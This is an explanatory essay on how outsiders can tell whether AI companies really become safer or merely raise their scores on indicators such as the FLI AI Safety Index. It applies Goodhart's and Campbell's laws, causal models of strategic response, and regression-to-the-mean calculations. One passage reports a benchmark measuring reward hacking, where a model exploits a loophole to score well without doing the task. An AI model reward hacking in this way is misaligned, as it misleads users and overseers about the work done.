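# Telling Real Safety Improvement from Indicator Gaming by AI Companies

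## The measures by which outsiders judge AI companies

Regulators, journalists, customers and outside researchers cannot inspect most of the work of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They judge how safely these companies work by what they can see: ratings from independent bodies, public promises, and the information that companies publish about their models. The companies know this and respond to it. A company may make its AI safer, which is the purpose of the measures, or it may raise its score while the danger stays the same, which is usually called gaming. The difficulty of telling the two apart is much older than AI. Schools, hospitals and police forces have all faced it, and economists and social scientists have written about it since the 1970s.

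### Why outsiders need indicators

Most of what makes an AI company safe or unsafe happens out of public view. The staff know which tests they ran on a model before its release and which they skipped, how well they guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and what happens to a colleague who objects to a launch. Outsiders learn these things only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them. An indicator is something outsiders can observe and score as a substitute for seeing a company's safety directly.

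School tests are an everyday example, since parents want their children to learn but can look up only their test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the goal as G and the measure as M, both functions of the state of the world, s. Here G(s) is how much the pupils have learned and M(s) is their average score. Somebody who cares about G but cannot observe it has to act on M, for instance by approving only schools where M(s) ≥ c, with c as the pass mark. This works as long as a high M goes with a high G. A teacher who explains fractions better raises both, but one who alters the marks raises only M, and the scores become a less reliable guide to learning. For AI companies, G is how safely a company develops and deploys AI, and M is whatever outsiders score.

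Two laws describe what happens to M once people start to act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated one in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. He wrote that a statistical regularity, such as one a central bank observes in the economy and then tries to steer by, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant, who quote both laws, think Campbell arguably came first.

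Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and its goal, which can weaken without anyone being dishonest. Campbell's law concerns what people do under pressure, and it adds that the activity itself suffers along with the indicator, as when a school drops music to make room for test practice. For AI companies, Goodhart's law is a reason to expect a safety score to become less informative as more people rely on it. Campbell's law is a reason to worry that the safety work will get worse, for example if researchers who would have tested models spend months on documents that graders like to see. Both laws describe tendencies, so neither rules out real improvement in response to a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and only the adversarial one needs a second party with aims of its own.

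### Ratings, commitments and disclosures

Outsiders use three kinds of indicators to judge AI companies. One is a rating, which is an outside body's judgement expressed as a grade or a number. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. It grades companies from A+ to F, mostly on their practices and documents. Other raters test the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the AI safety startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though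 it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

A commitment is a public promise about future conduct. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies, all of which had signed. They had pledged to write safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, and to state the conditions under which they would pause development. By December 2024, three of the six (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) had published a framework. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it would keep a promise to pause, because the conditions may never have arisen and the company can rewrite the promise.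 Reviewers for the 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause.

A disclosure is information that a company releases about its models, practices or incidents, by choice or because the law requires it. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after some period of broad internal use, when staff could use the model but the public could not. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), no other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. The disclosure allowed reviewers to criticise OpenAI, and the index now recommends that the company evaluate a model's risks before broad internal use. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that did not disclose this handled it better or worse.

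The three kinds of measure influence one another. FLI's reviewers consider both disclosures and commitments when they rate companies. In 2026 four companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no published safety framework, yet they received a small amount of credit in that category for having signed relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Researchers also score disclosure separately. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities measure how much companies publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 to 40 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, though part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies. A company can score well on the index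 with a poor model.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its index, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The Summer 2026 edition is the latest on its website. FLI staff produced that edition in four steps.

The staff first chose 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). An indicator may be a practice, such as paying outsiders who find weaknesses in a model, or a result, such as a score on a public safety benchmark. Two indicators were new in 2026, one on how companies handle serious incidents and one on military use. The staff favour indicators for which the available evidence shows differences between companies. They left safety precautions without such evidence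 out of the first edition, so a practice that outsiders cannot observe does not count, even if it is important.

Next they chose the companies, mainly by their models' rank on the public leaderboard Arena in April 2026, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

In the third step, FLI gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents: the companies' own reports on their models, research papers, policy documents, interviews, press investigations and benchmark results. FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protection, internal use of new models, and financial ties to external testers. Five of the nine companies answered.

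In the last step, seven outside experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They graded against an absolute standard, not by ranking the companies. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could let one indicator decide the grade. The letters convert to numbers on the American scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, C+ is 2.3, F is 0). FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

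The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, one indicator in Governance and Accountability would make up about 4% of the overall score, and one in Information Sharing less than 2%. The real weights are unknown, since reviewers choose their own.

| Company | Summer 2026 score | Printed grade | Winter 2025 score |
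|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C (table), C+ (text) | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The report gives OpenAI a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beneath it, so the numerical score is the safer guide. The C is probably correct, because the overall grades in all four editions fit a single rule: a company receives the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28, down from 2.31 and a C+ in December 2025. That difference of 0.03 points is almost no evidence about OpenAI's safety. The panel also changed between the two editions, as two reviewers left and one joined, reducing it from eight to seven. The drops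 of about half a point each at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to such changes.

### What the index cannot establish

FLI's staff list several limits of their scores. The most basic is that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that does not protect them. The staff also cannot verify companies' claims, so they have to assume that official reports are truthful, which they call a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". Silence makes a careful company look worse than it is and a flattering report makes a careless one look better, so raising or lowering every score would not correct the errors.

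The index's coverage is also limited. Its Current Harms domain rests largely on benchmarks, and one reviewer objected that it is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Benchmarks do not capture a chatbot's part in a user's self-harm, for instance, and FLI advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. Safety culture is hard to document, so the index may undervalue it. The companies also work under different laws. The Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. From the next edition on, FLI gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation alongside the evidence.

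The method has two more weaknesses that FLI does not list as limits. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or put a margin of error on any score. Also, two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern a company's dealings with FLI. One is whether the company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company may refuse to sign because it takes the risk lightly, but it may equally refuse because it disagrees with FLI about policy.

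### What hangs on the grades, and how companies respond

Each edition gets press coverage. After the first, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) web page collected the coverage, including a Tom's Guide headline about Meta's F. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) covered the December 2025 edition, as did Fortune (2025). In July 2026, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) featured the ranking prominently, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. A bad grade is thus a public embarrassment, but it is much less clear whether it loses a company customers, investors or recruits.

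Laws have also begun to require some of what the index scores. California's SB 53 was the first American law to make frontier AI companies disclose safety information about catastrophic risks, and New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws too. In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and signing it is one of FLI's indicators. For the 2026 edition, FLI mapped its domains to these rules and gave the map to its reviewers as background, not as a grading standard. The same safety framework can now earn a company a better grade and help it meet a legal duty. FLI observed that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Crediting the index with those frameworks therefore requires showing that the deadlines alone don't explain them.

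The survey is a cleaner place to look for a response to the index, because no law obliges a company to fill it in.

| Edition | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 2 of 6 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 3 of 7 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 5 of 8 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 5 of 9 |

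From the start, FLI gave companies a reason to answer its survey. In 2024 it lowered the transparency grade of companies that did not engage with the survey by one step. The two companies that answered, xAI and Zhipu AI, each received a C in that domain, the highest grade among the six companies, while xAI got a D or an F in every other domain. Anthropic, which only pointed FLI to material it had already published, got a D+. Adding back one step would raise that to a C-, still below xAI's C, so the penalty alone does not explain why xAI scored higher.

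Participation then grew until December 2025. The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed completing the survey among the progress highlights of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described five leading companies as taking part "for the first time". That wording is loose, since OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all answered before. The index urged the three companies that had not answered to do so. Meta did in 2026, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not, and xAI, which had answered three times, stopped answering.

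Companies have also followed advice on what to publish, though unevenly. In July 2025 FLI gave examples of how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It suggested that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. In December 2025 Anthropic shared more details of its policy with FLI and promised a public version, which it had published by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta partly followed the suggestion, through survey answers or related documents, and xAI published nothing of the kind. The timing is consistent with a response to the index, but SB 53 may also explain some of the changes. That law, which includes protections for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, came into force in January 2026, between Anthropic's promise and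 the next edition of the index.

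## What counts as improvement and what counts as gaming

A company can respond to an indicator without becoming safer, so showing that it responded is not enough to show that it improved. Similarly, pupils who want a university place can raise their class rank by studying harder or by changing to a school where they will rank nearer the top, but only studying makes them better students. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) uses such examples to introduce research on people who adapt to the algorithms that judge them.

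*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) calls an indicator a proxy and the hidden quality it stands for the key characteristic. *When Users Control the Algorithms* (Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) summarizes that paper's definition of gaming as altering the proxy without changing what it represents. Under this definition, a borrower who pays off debt to raise a credit score is not gaming, because the borrower has become more creditworthy.

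That definition works well for borrowers and pupils, but it is harder to apply to AI companies because they rarely change one thing at a time and would have made some of the changes anyway. An exact definition must specify what to compare a change with.

### Improvement as a causal effect

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement in the way that a medical trial defines the effect of a drug. The scoring rule is the treatment, and the question is how exposure to it changes the people it judges. In short form, their definition is

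I(f) = E[Y after the response] − E[Y]

Here f is the scoring rule, which for AI companies is how outsiders turn what they observe into a grade. The score it produces is the indicator, M. Y is the quality the scorer cares about, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the goal, G. The response is whatever people or companies change about themselves because they know f. E is the average over everyone the rule judges, so E[Y] is the average quality if nobody adapts. I(f) is how much adapting to the rule raises or lowers that average. Miller and colleagues say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

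Their full formula compares each company with itself, under its original features and under its new ones. A company starts with observable features x, such as its published documents and test results, and responds to f by moving to new features, Δ(x, f). Miller and colleagues ask what Y would have been with the features Δ(x, f), given that the features were originally x. Comparing different companies would not be enough. If companies with detailed safety frameworks are safer than those without, that may be because careful companies are more likely to write frameworks.

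Miller and colleagues give the example of a firm that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, the extra contributions won't change applicants' skill. The data on past applicants can look the same in both cases. Similarly, writing a safety framework may oblige a company to run tests it would otherwise skip, or the framework may only describe tests that a careful company already runs. Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who designs rules that reliably bring improvement must have worked out causal relations of this kind.

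### A superficial score can still bring real improvement

Outsiders cannot always tell improvement from gaming by scoring only the causes of safety. Some of the models in Podimata's survey use this distinction, so that changing a causal feature can bring genuine improvement and changing a proxy is gaming, but Miller and colleagues give an example in which this rule of thumb fails.

In the example, X is a feature that affects the goal Y, and Z is a feature that only reflects Y. For an AI company, X could be engineers' effort to remove dangerous behaviour from a model, Y how safely the model behaves, and Z the model's result on a public test. Y equals X plus random noise, and Z equals Y plus more noise. The score depends only on Z, so it rewards the company for something that does not make the model safer.

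The company chooses a change a in X and a change b in Z, and it pays a cost:

cost = ½ (C11·a² + 2·C12·a·b + C22·b²)

C11 determines the cost of changing X alone, and C22 the cost of changing Z alone. If C12 is negative, raising X and Z together costs less than raising them separately, and if it is positive, it costs more. Miller and colleagues also require the cost matrix to have a determinant of 1, so C11·C22 − C12² = 1, which simplifies the algebra. The company gains one unit for each point of score, so it picks a and b to maximize b minus the cost. Setting both derivatives to zero gives C11·a + C12·b = 0 and C12·a + C22·b = 1, so a = −C12 and b = C11. Since Y moves one for one with X, the improvement I(f) is −C12.

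Three sets of costs give three different results:

| Raising X and Z together is | C11 | C12 | C22 | Change in X | Change in score | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheaper than separately | 2 | −1 | 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| neither cheaper nor dearer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| dearer than separately | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

One company finds it cheaper to work on real safety and its test result together than separately, perhaps because engineers who fix a model's faults also learn how to do well on the test. If this company changed only its test result, the best it could do would be to raise it by 1 at a cost of ½, for a net gain of ½. By also working on real safety, it raises the result by 2 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1, so it becomes safer because that is the more profitable way to get a better score. If doing both is more expensive, perhaps because the same few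 engineers would have to do both jobs, the company moves people from safety work to polishing the test result, and the model gets worse.

The company that works on safety and the company that neglects it both gain two points on the test, at the same cost, so anyone who sees only the scores cannot tell them apart. The score also overstates the progress of the company that improves. Before anyone responded to the rule, one extra point of safety brought one extra point on the test, but now the company's safety has risen by one point and its score by two. A single response can therefore both improve safety and inflate the score.

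Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, reach a similar result without any link between the costs. In their model, a change in X carries through to safety, Y, and each point of Y adds k points to the score, Z. A company with a fixed budget can therefore raise Z by improving safety through X or by changing Z directly. If the cost of each change is its square, the best response is to change X by k units for every unit of direct change in Z. This puts about 1% of the budget into X when k = 0.1 and 90% when k = 3. A score that follows safety closely can therefore be a good incentive even though changing the score directly does not improve safety.

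Yan and colleagues think this may explain why universities rely on recommendation letters. A letter does not make an applicant better at research, but applicants can hardly change what their professors write, so the most efficient way to get a good letter may be to do good research. By the same reasoning, outsiders should prefer indicators that a company can hardly change except by working on safety. A form that the communications staff can fill in would not qualify, but a test that outsiders run on a model they chose might.

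### Effort drawn to what outsiders measure

The link between costs comes from an older argument in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay tied to results makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention towards the tasks that affect their pay. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the basic skills on the tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

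Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the reward for the measured task should be when nobody can measure the other one. If task 1 is the measured task and task 2 the unmeasured one, the best reward per point is

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The C terms have the same meaning as before, but for effort on the two tasks. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. Both make the denominator larger, so a noisy measure deserves a smaller reward. The numerator depends on whether effort on one task makes the other easier or harder. If B1, B2 and C22 are all 1 and the measure has no noise, then α = 1 − C12. The best reward is 1.5 if effort on one task makes the other easier (C12 = −0.5), 1 if the tasks are unrelated, and 0.5 if they compete (C12 = 0.5).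 If they compete strongly enough, the best reward is zero or negative, even though the measured task is useful and the measure is perfectly accurate.

They also describe a case in which the principal should offer no incentive. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful or gives helpful advice. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder can shift attention freely between that part and speed, any bonus for finishing early will draw all the attention to speed, so the best contract is a fixed price. For AI companies, this would be an argument against grading them on anything until outsiders can grade the important things.

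That conclusion depends on an assumption that is doubtful for AI companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how to divide it, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. An AI company under pressure to release its next model has strong reasons to neglect work that nobody measures, and it would still have them if the grades were removed. The more useful lesson is narrower. Giving documents a heavy weight does the most damage when the people who write them would otherwise be testing models.

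As another remedy, the two economists suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A company could employ separate staff to deal with raters and leave its safety researchers alone. This would protect the research, but it would also weaken the connection between the research and the score that made the score useful, because the staff who deal with raters could raise it without involving the researchers.

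### Nine combinations of score and safety

The formula for I(f) includes the goal but not the score, so outsiders need to consider both to classify one company's response. The table lists the possible combinations, with each rise or fall measured against what would have happened if the company had not responded to the indicator.

| | Safety (G) rises | Safety (G) stays the same | Safety (G) falls |
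|---|---|---|---|
| **Score (M) rises** | Improvement that the score rewards | Gaming | Gaming that does harm |
| **Score (M) stays the same** | Improvement without reward | No effect | Harm that the score misses |
| **Score (M) falls** | Improvement that the score punishes | A lower score for the same safety | Harm that the score registers |

A company can become safer without raising its score on a safety index. Suppose a poor security grade prompts the directors to order a full review, which finds a weakness in the company's internal systems that no rater had asked about. The staff fix it without disclosing it, as security staff often prefer. The index has led to a real improvement that its readers won't see.

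A score can also fall because a company improves, so outsiders who look for progress only among rising scores will miss such improvements. If managers encourage staff to report faults, more reports will come in, and a rater who counts reports may think the company has become more careless. Honesty can also lower a score, since a disclosure such as OpenAI's about the timing of its external tests gives reviewers something to criticise.

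Gaming can reduce safety as well as waste effort. The company that neglected safety work to raise its test score became less safe as its score rose, which is the outcome Campbell's law describes.

### Motive and the baseline

Some cases fit less easily into the table, and working through them shows whether a company's motives matter and what exactly the comparison is.

Suppose a company hires a safety team only because an index gives credit for having one. The managers do not care about the work, but the team finds dangerous faults and the company fixes them. This is an improvement because the company is safer than it would have been, just as the borrower who pays off debt only for the credit score really is more creditworthy. The formula rightly leaves out motive, since outsiders cannot observe managers' motives and a repair helps the people a dangerous model might harm just as much whatever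 the reason for it.

Motive still helps predict what will happen next. If the company hired its team for the rating, it may dismiss the team when the index drops that indicator or when a rival stops competing for the grade. It may also overrule the team whenever nobody outside would notice. The formula for the effect on the goal doesn't include a time of measurement, so a claim of improvement should name a date. For example, the team may have made the company safer by the end of 2026 but have no effect by 2028.

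The reverse case is a sincere programme that achieves nothing. For example, a company worried about its safety culture sends every employee on a course, and reviewers raise its score, but nobody behaves differently. By the definition, the rise in score is gaming, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone. If good intentions were enough, a useless programme would count as an improvement whenever the company believed in it. Well-meant schemes fail outside AI too. Miller and colleagues mention rewards for punctuality, which sound likely to make employees more productive, although the evidence suggests that they do not.

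Publishing a good policy that already existed is harder to classify. Suppose a company's security deserves 7 out of 10, but reviewers give it a 4 because it has published nothing. It publishes its policy and the score rises to 7. The company is no safer than before, unless publication changes how people behave, for instance by telling staff about whistleblower protections they did not know they had. Suppose a second company's security deserves the 4 it receives, and the company raises its score to 7 by publishing a flattering document. Both scores have risen by 3 without any change in safety, so both cases count as gaming. But the first company's score is now accurate, while the second's is 3 points too high.

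Yan and colleagues address this by judging a scoring rule separately on how close its scores come to the real outcome and how much it improves that outcome. The careful company's disclosure makes the scores more accurate without making anything safer. This helps readers compare companies within one edition of an index, but readers who compare two editions would be wrong to take the extra 3 points as progress. Calling the disclosure "gaming" means only that the rise is not evidence of greater safety, and it would be unfair to use the word to criticize the company.

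The last case is a change that a company had planned before the rating. Suppose its safety was at 5 last year and would have reached 7 this year under its existing plans. If it reaches 7, the rating has had no effect. If it reaches 8, the rating has added one point. If it reaches only 6 because staff spent the year preparing evidence for reviewers, safety is one point lower than it would have been without the rating, even though the company is safer than it was last year. The baseline, E[Y] in the formula, is therefore the level that safety would have reached without the indicator, and last year's level is only a guess at it.

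Companies will sometimes cite an earlier plan to show that they were not chasing a grade. That depends on whether they would have made the plan without FLI's index, which cannot be determined from the plan's date. FLI has published the index since December 2024, so a plan from early 2026 may itself be a response to it.

The baseline also has to specify which outside pressures to remove. Suppose either California's SB 53 or the index alone would have led a company to publish a safety framework. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each has no effect by that measure, but with both removed there would be no framework. Someone deciding whether the index is worth keeping should take the law as given, while someone asking whether outside pressure works at all should compare the company with one that faced neither.

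### Objections to the definition

*Miller and colleagues' test averages over companies.* A rule can therefore pass it while most companies get worse. If three of nine companies become 4 points safer and the other six become 1 point less safe, the average rises by about 0.7 points. The average can also hide improvement. If one company had each of the three sets of costs in the example above, the effects would be +1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. Taken literally, the definition would then class the rule as incentivising gaming, although one of the companies improved.

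Podimata describes research in which the people judged by a rule differ in their starting points, how hard it is for them to adapt and how much they know about the rule. AI companies differ in these ways too. A large company can spare staff to study an index, while a small one may not have read it. Miller and colleagues partly address this with a second definition, which measures improvement for individuals with the same features x. This definition is better for judging a company's conduct.

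The average across companies is still useful because one company's improvement can weaken another. If a company raises its grade by hiring five safety researchers from a rival, it has improved, but the rival has lost the same five people and the industry may be no safer. To judge whether an index makes AI safer, we have to consider its total effect on all companies, including those that nobody grades.

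*It treats doing nothing as gaming.* If no company reacts to an index, I(f) is zero. Because the definition counts everything that is not improvement as gaming, an index that everyone ignores incentivises gaming. Miller and colleagues' informal description is narrower and counts a response as gaming when it changes the score but not the quality behind it. Combining the two solves most of the problem. A response is then gaming only if the score rises and safety does not, and an index that nobody reacts to has no effect. Their formula also tests whether a scoring rule is worth having, not how a particular company responds to it, so outsiders who want to judge a company need the table instead.

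*The word "gaming" usually implies disapproval.* Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually mean that gaming is bad and improvement good, and that "bad" usually means bad for whoever runs the system. They cite a case study of how people come to see search engine optimisation, the business of making websites rank higher in search results, as ethical or unethical. Burrell and colleagues studied 8,875 posts about Twitter's algorithm from late 2018 and early 2019 and found users trying to influence it for many reasons, many of them well justified, such as reaching a wider audience. They call for clearer definitions of legitimate and illegitimate control. They also quote Bambauer and Zarsky, who think that gamers' motives run "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble".

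In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom argues that people subject to automated decisions in insurance, health and welfare should have a right to game the AI systems involved, as a way to contest those decisions. *From threat to opportunity* (2025) notes that technology companies often cite the danger of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret.

These defences are strongest when a weak person faces a powerful institution. With AI companies, the balance of power is closer to the reverse. The companies hold the information and the money, a nonprofit grades them, and the public bears much of the risk if the grades are misleading. A benefit claimant's need to eat is a stronger reason to tolerate a misleading score than a company's freedom to manage its reputation. But a company may have honest reasons to reject an indicator, as with FLI's statement on superintelligence.

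The moral overtones of "gaming" matter less because the causal definition depends only on what happened to safety, not on whose side one takes. A response that does nothing for safety is not an improvement, even if a rater recommended it. *From threat to opportunity* instead defines gaming as trying to secure a better outcome than the system's design intended. By that standard, a company that publishes a document because FLI advised it to is not gaming, even if the document changes nothing, because the company did what the designers wanted. But a company that became safer in a way the designers had not thought of could be accused of gaming.

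*Safety has no agreed unit.* Miller and colleagues assume that Y is a number, but nobody has a scale on which one company's safety is 5 and another's is 7, and the figures in the examples here are made up. Counting accidents would not provide a scale, because much of AI safety concerns accidents that have not happened. But the key characteristic is hard to measure in almost every case that Bambauer and Zarsky discuss. One example is a borrower's future ability to repay, and lenders can still say that some borrowers have become less risky.

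The lack of a unit for measuring safety matters more for some questions than for others. To call one company's response an improvement, outsiders only need to judge whether the company is safer than it would otherwise have been. Averaging across companies requires more than this kind of ranking, because someone has to judge whether a small gain at one company outweighs a large loss at another.

Even a ranking can fail when safety has several parts. Suppose a company responds to an index by protecting its model weights better, but does so with resources it would have used to test its next model more thoroughly. Outsiders can report both changes, but to say whether the company is safer overall, they have to decide how much each part matters, as FLI does when it gives each of its six domains one sixth of the overall score.

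## Scores that rise without any response by the company

A company's score can change even if the company does nothing differently. Reviewers make mistakes, panels gain and lose members, and a test can stop measuring what it used to measure. A rise with one of these causes is neither improvement nor gaming, because both are responses to an indicator. To explain a rise, outsiders therefore need to know how large a rise to expect from chance.

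### Luck in the highest scores

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest case regressional Goodhart. They assume that the score is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Suppose the noise averages zero, so the score is too high about as often as it is too low. A company can then score high because it is very safe, because the reviewers overrated it, or, most often, because of both. The companies at the top of a ranking are therefore less safe, on average, than their scores suggest, and those at the bottom are safer. This happens even if the reviewers are honest and no company knows about the index. Manheim and Garrabrant think it is unavoidable, because anyone who selects on an inexact measure also selects on its errors.

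Garrabrant used basketball as an example in an earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best professional, who by his account was only 6′3″. He considers this the most benign kind of Goodhart effect because the option with the highest score is still the best choice. Likewise, the company with the highest safety score is still, on average, the best choice for somebody who wants the safest one, but anyone who takes that score at face value will be too optimistic about how safe the company is.

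The same noise moves scores over time. A company that scored badly partly through bad luck will probably have better luck in the next edition, so its score will tend to rise even if it does nothing. Suppose a newspaper criticises the three lowest-ranked companies and all three score higher six months later. Some of that rise would have happened without the criticism, though readers may credit the newspaper. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, hence the term "regressional".

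### How far to discount the Summer 2026 scores

The size of the correction depends on how much of the spread in the scores is error. The nine overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index have a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation (their typical distance from the mean) of 0.80. Suppose the panel's error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between companies, is then

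1 − 0.4²/0.8² = 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75

The best estimate of a company's true score is only 75% as far from the mean as its measured score. Anthropic scored 2.66, 1.39 above the mean of 1.27, so its estimate is 1.27 + 0.75 × 1.39 = 2.31. Mistral scored 0.33, and its estimate rises to 0.57.

| Assumed error | Reliability | Anthropic (scored 2.66) | Mistral (scored 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 2.57 | 0.39 |
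| 0.4 | 0.75 | 2.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.86 |

The ranking stays the same at every level of error but becomes less certain as the error grows. With an error of 0.4 and normally distributed scores, there is about a 72% probability that Anthropic's true score is higher than OpenAI's.

The 0.4 is an assumption, because the individual grades are confidential, but outsiders can estimate what would produce an error of that size. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and each is typically off by a full letter grade. If their errors in different domains are unrelated, the overall score averages 30 separate errors, which gives it an error of 1/√30, or 0.18. If instead each reviewer has a general opinion of a company that shifts all six grades equally, there are only five separate errors, and the overall error is 1/√5, or 0.45. An error of 0.4 therefore implies that reviewers carry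 much of their opinion of a company from one domain to the next.

The calculation also treats the nine companies as one group, although their scores look more like two, with three companies between 2.0 and 2.7 and six below 1.4. The top three scores have a standard deviation of only 0.27, so an error of 0.4 could account for all the differences among them.

### How much the scores moved between editions

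If each edition has an independent error of 0.4, the difference between two editions has an error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. None of the eight companies that FLI graded in both December 2025 and July 2026 had a score change that large, so under this assumption chance alone could explain all the changes. DeepSeek fell by 0.55, xAI by 0.52 and Z.ai by 0.24, Meta rose by 0.22, and the other four fell by 0.11 or less.

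The changes between the two editions are too small for independent errors of 0.4. Errors that large should have moved two or three of the eight scores by more than 0.57. The changes have a standard deviation of only about 0.25, and such errors would produce a spread that narrow about one time in fifty. The scores in the two editions have a correlation of 0.96. Regression to the mean would also have lowered Anthropic's score from 2.67 in December to about 2.2 in July, but it scored 2.66.

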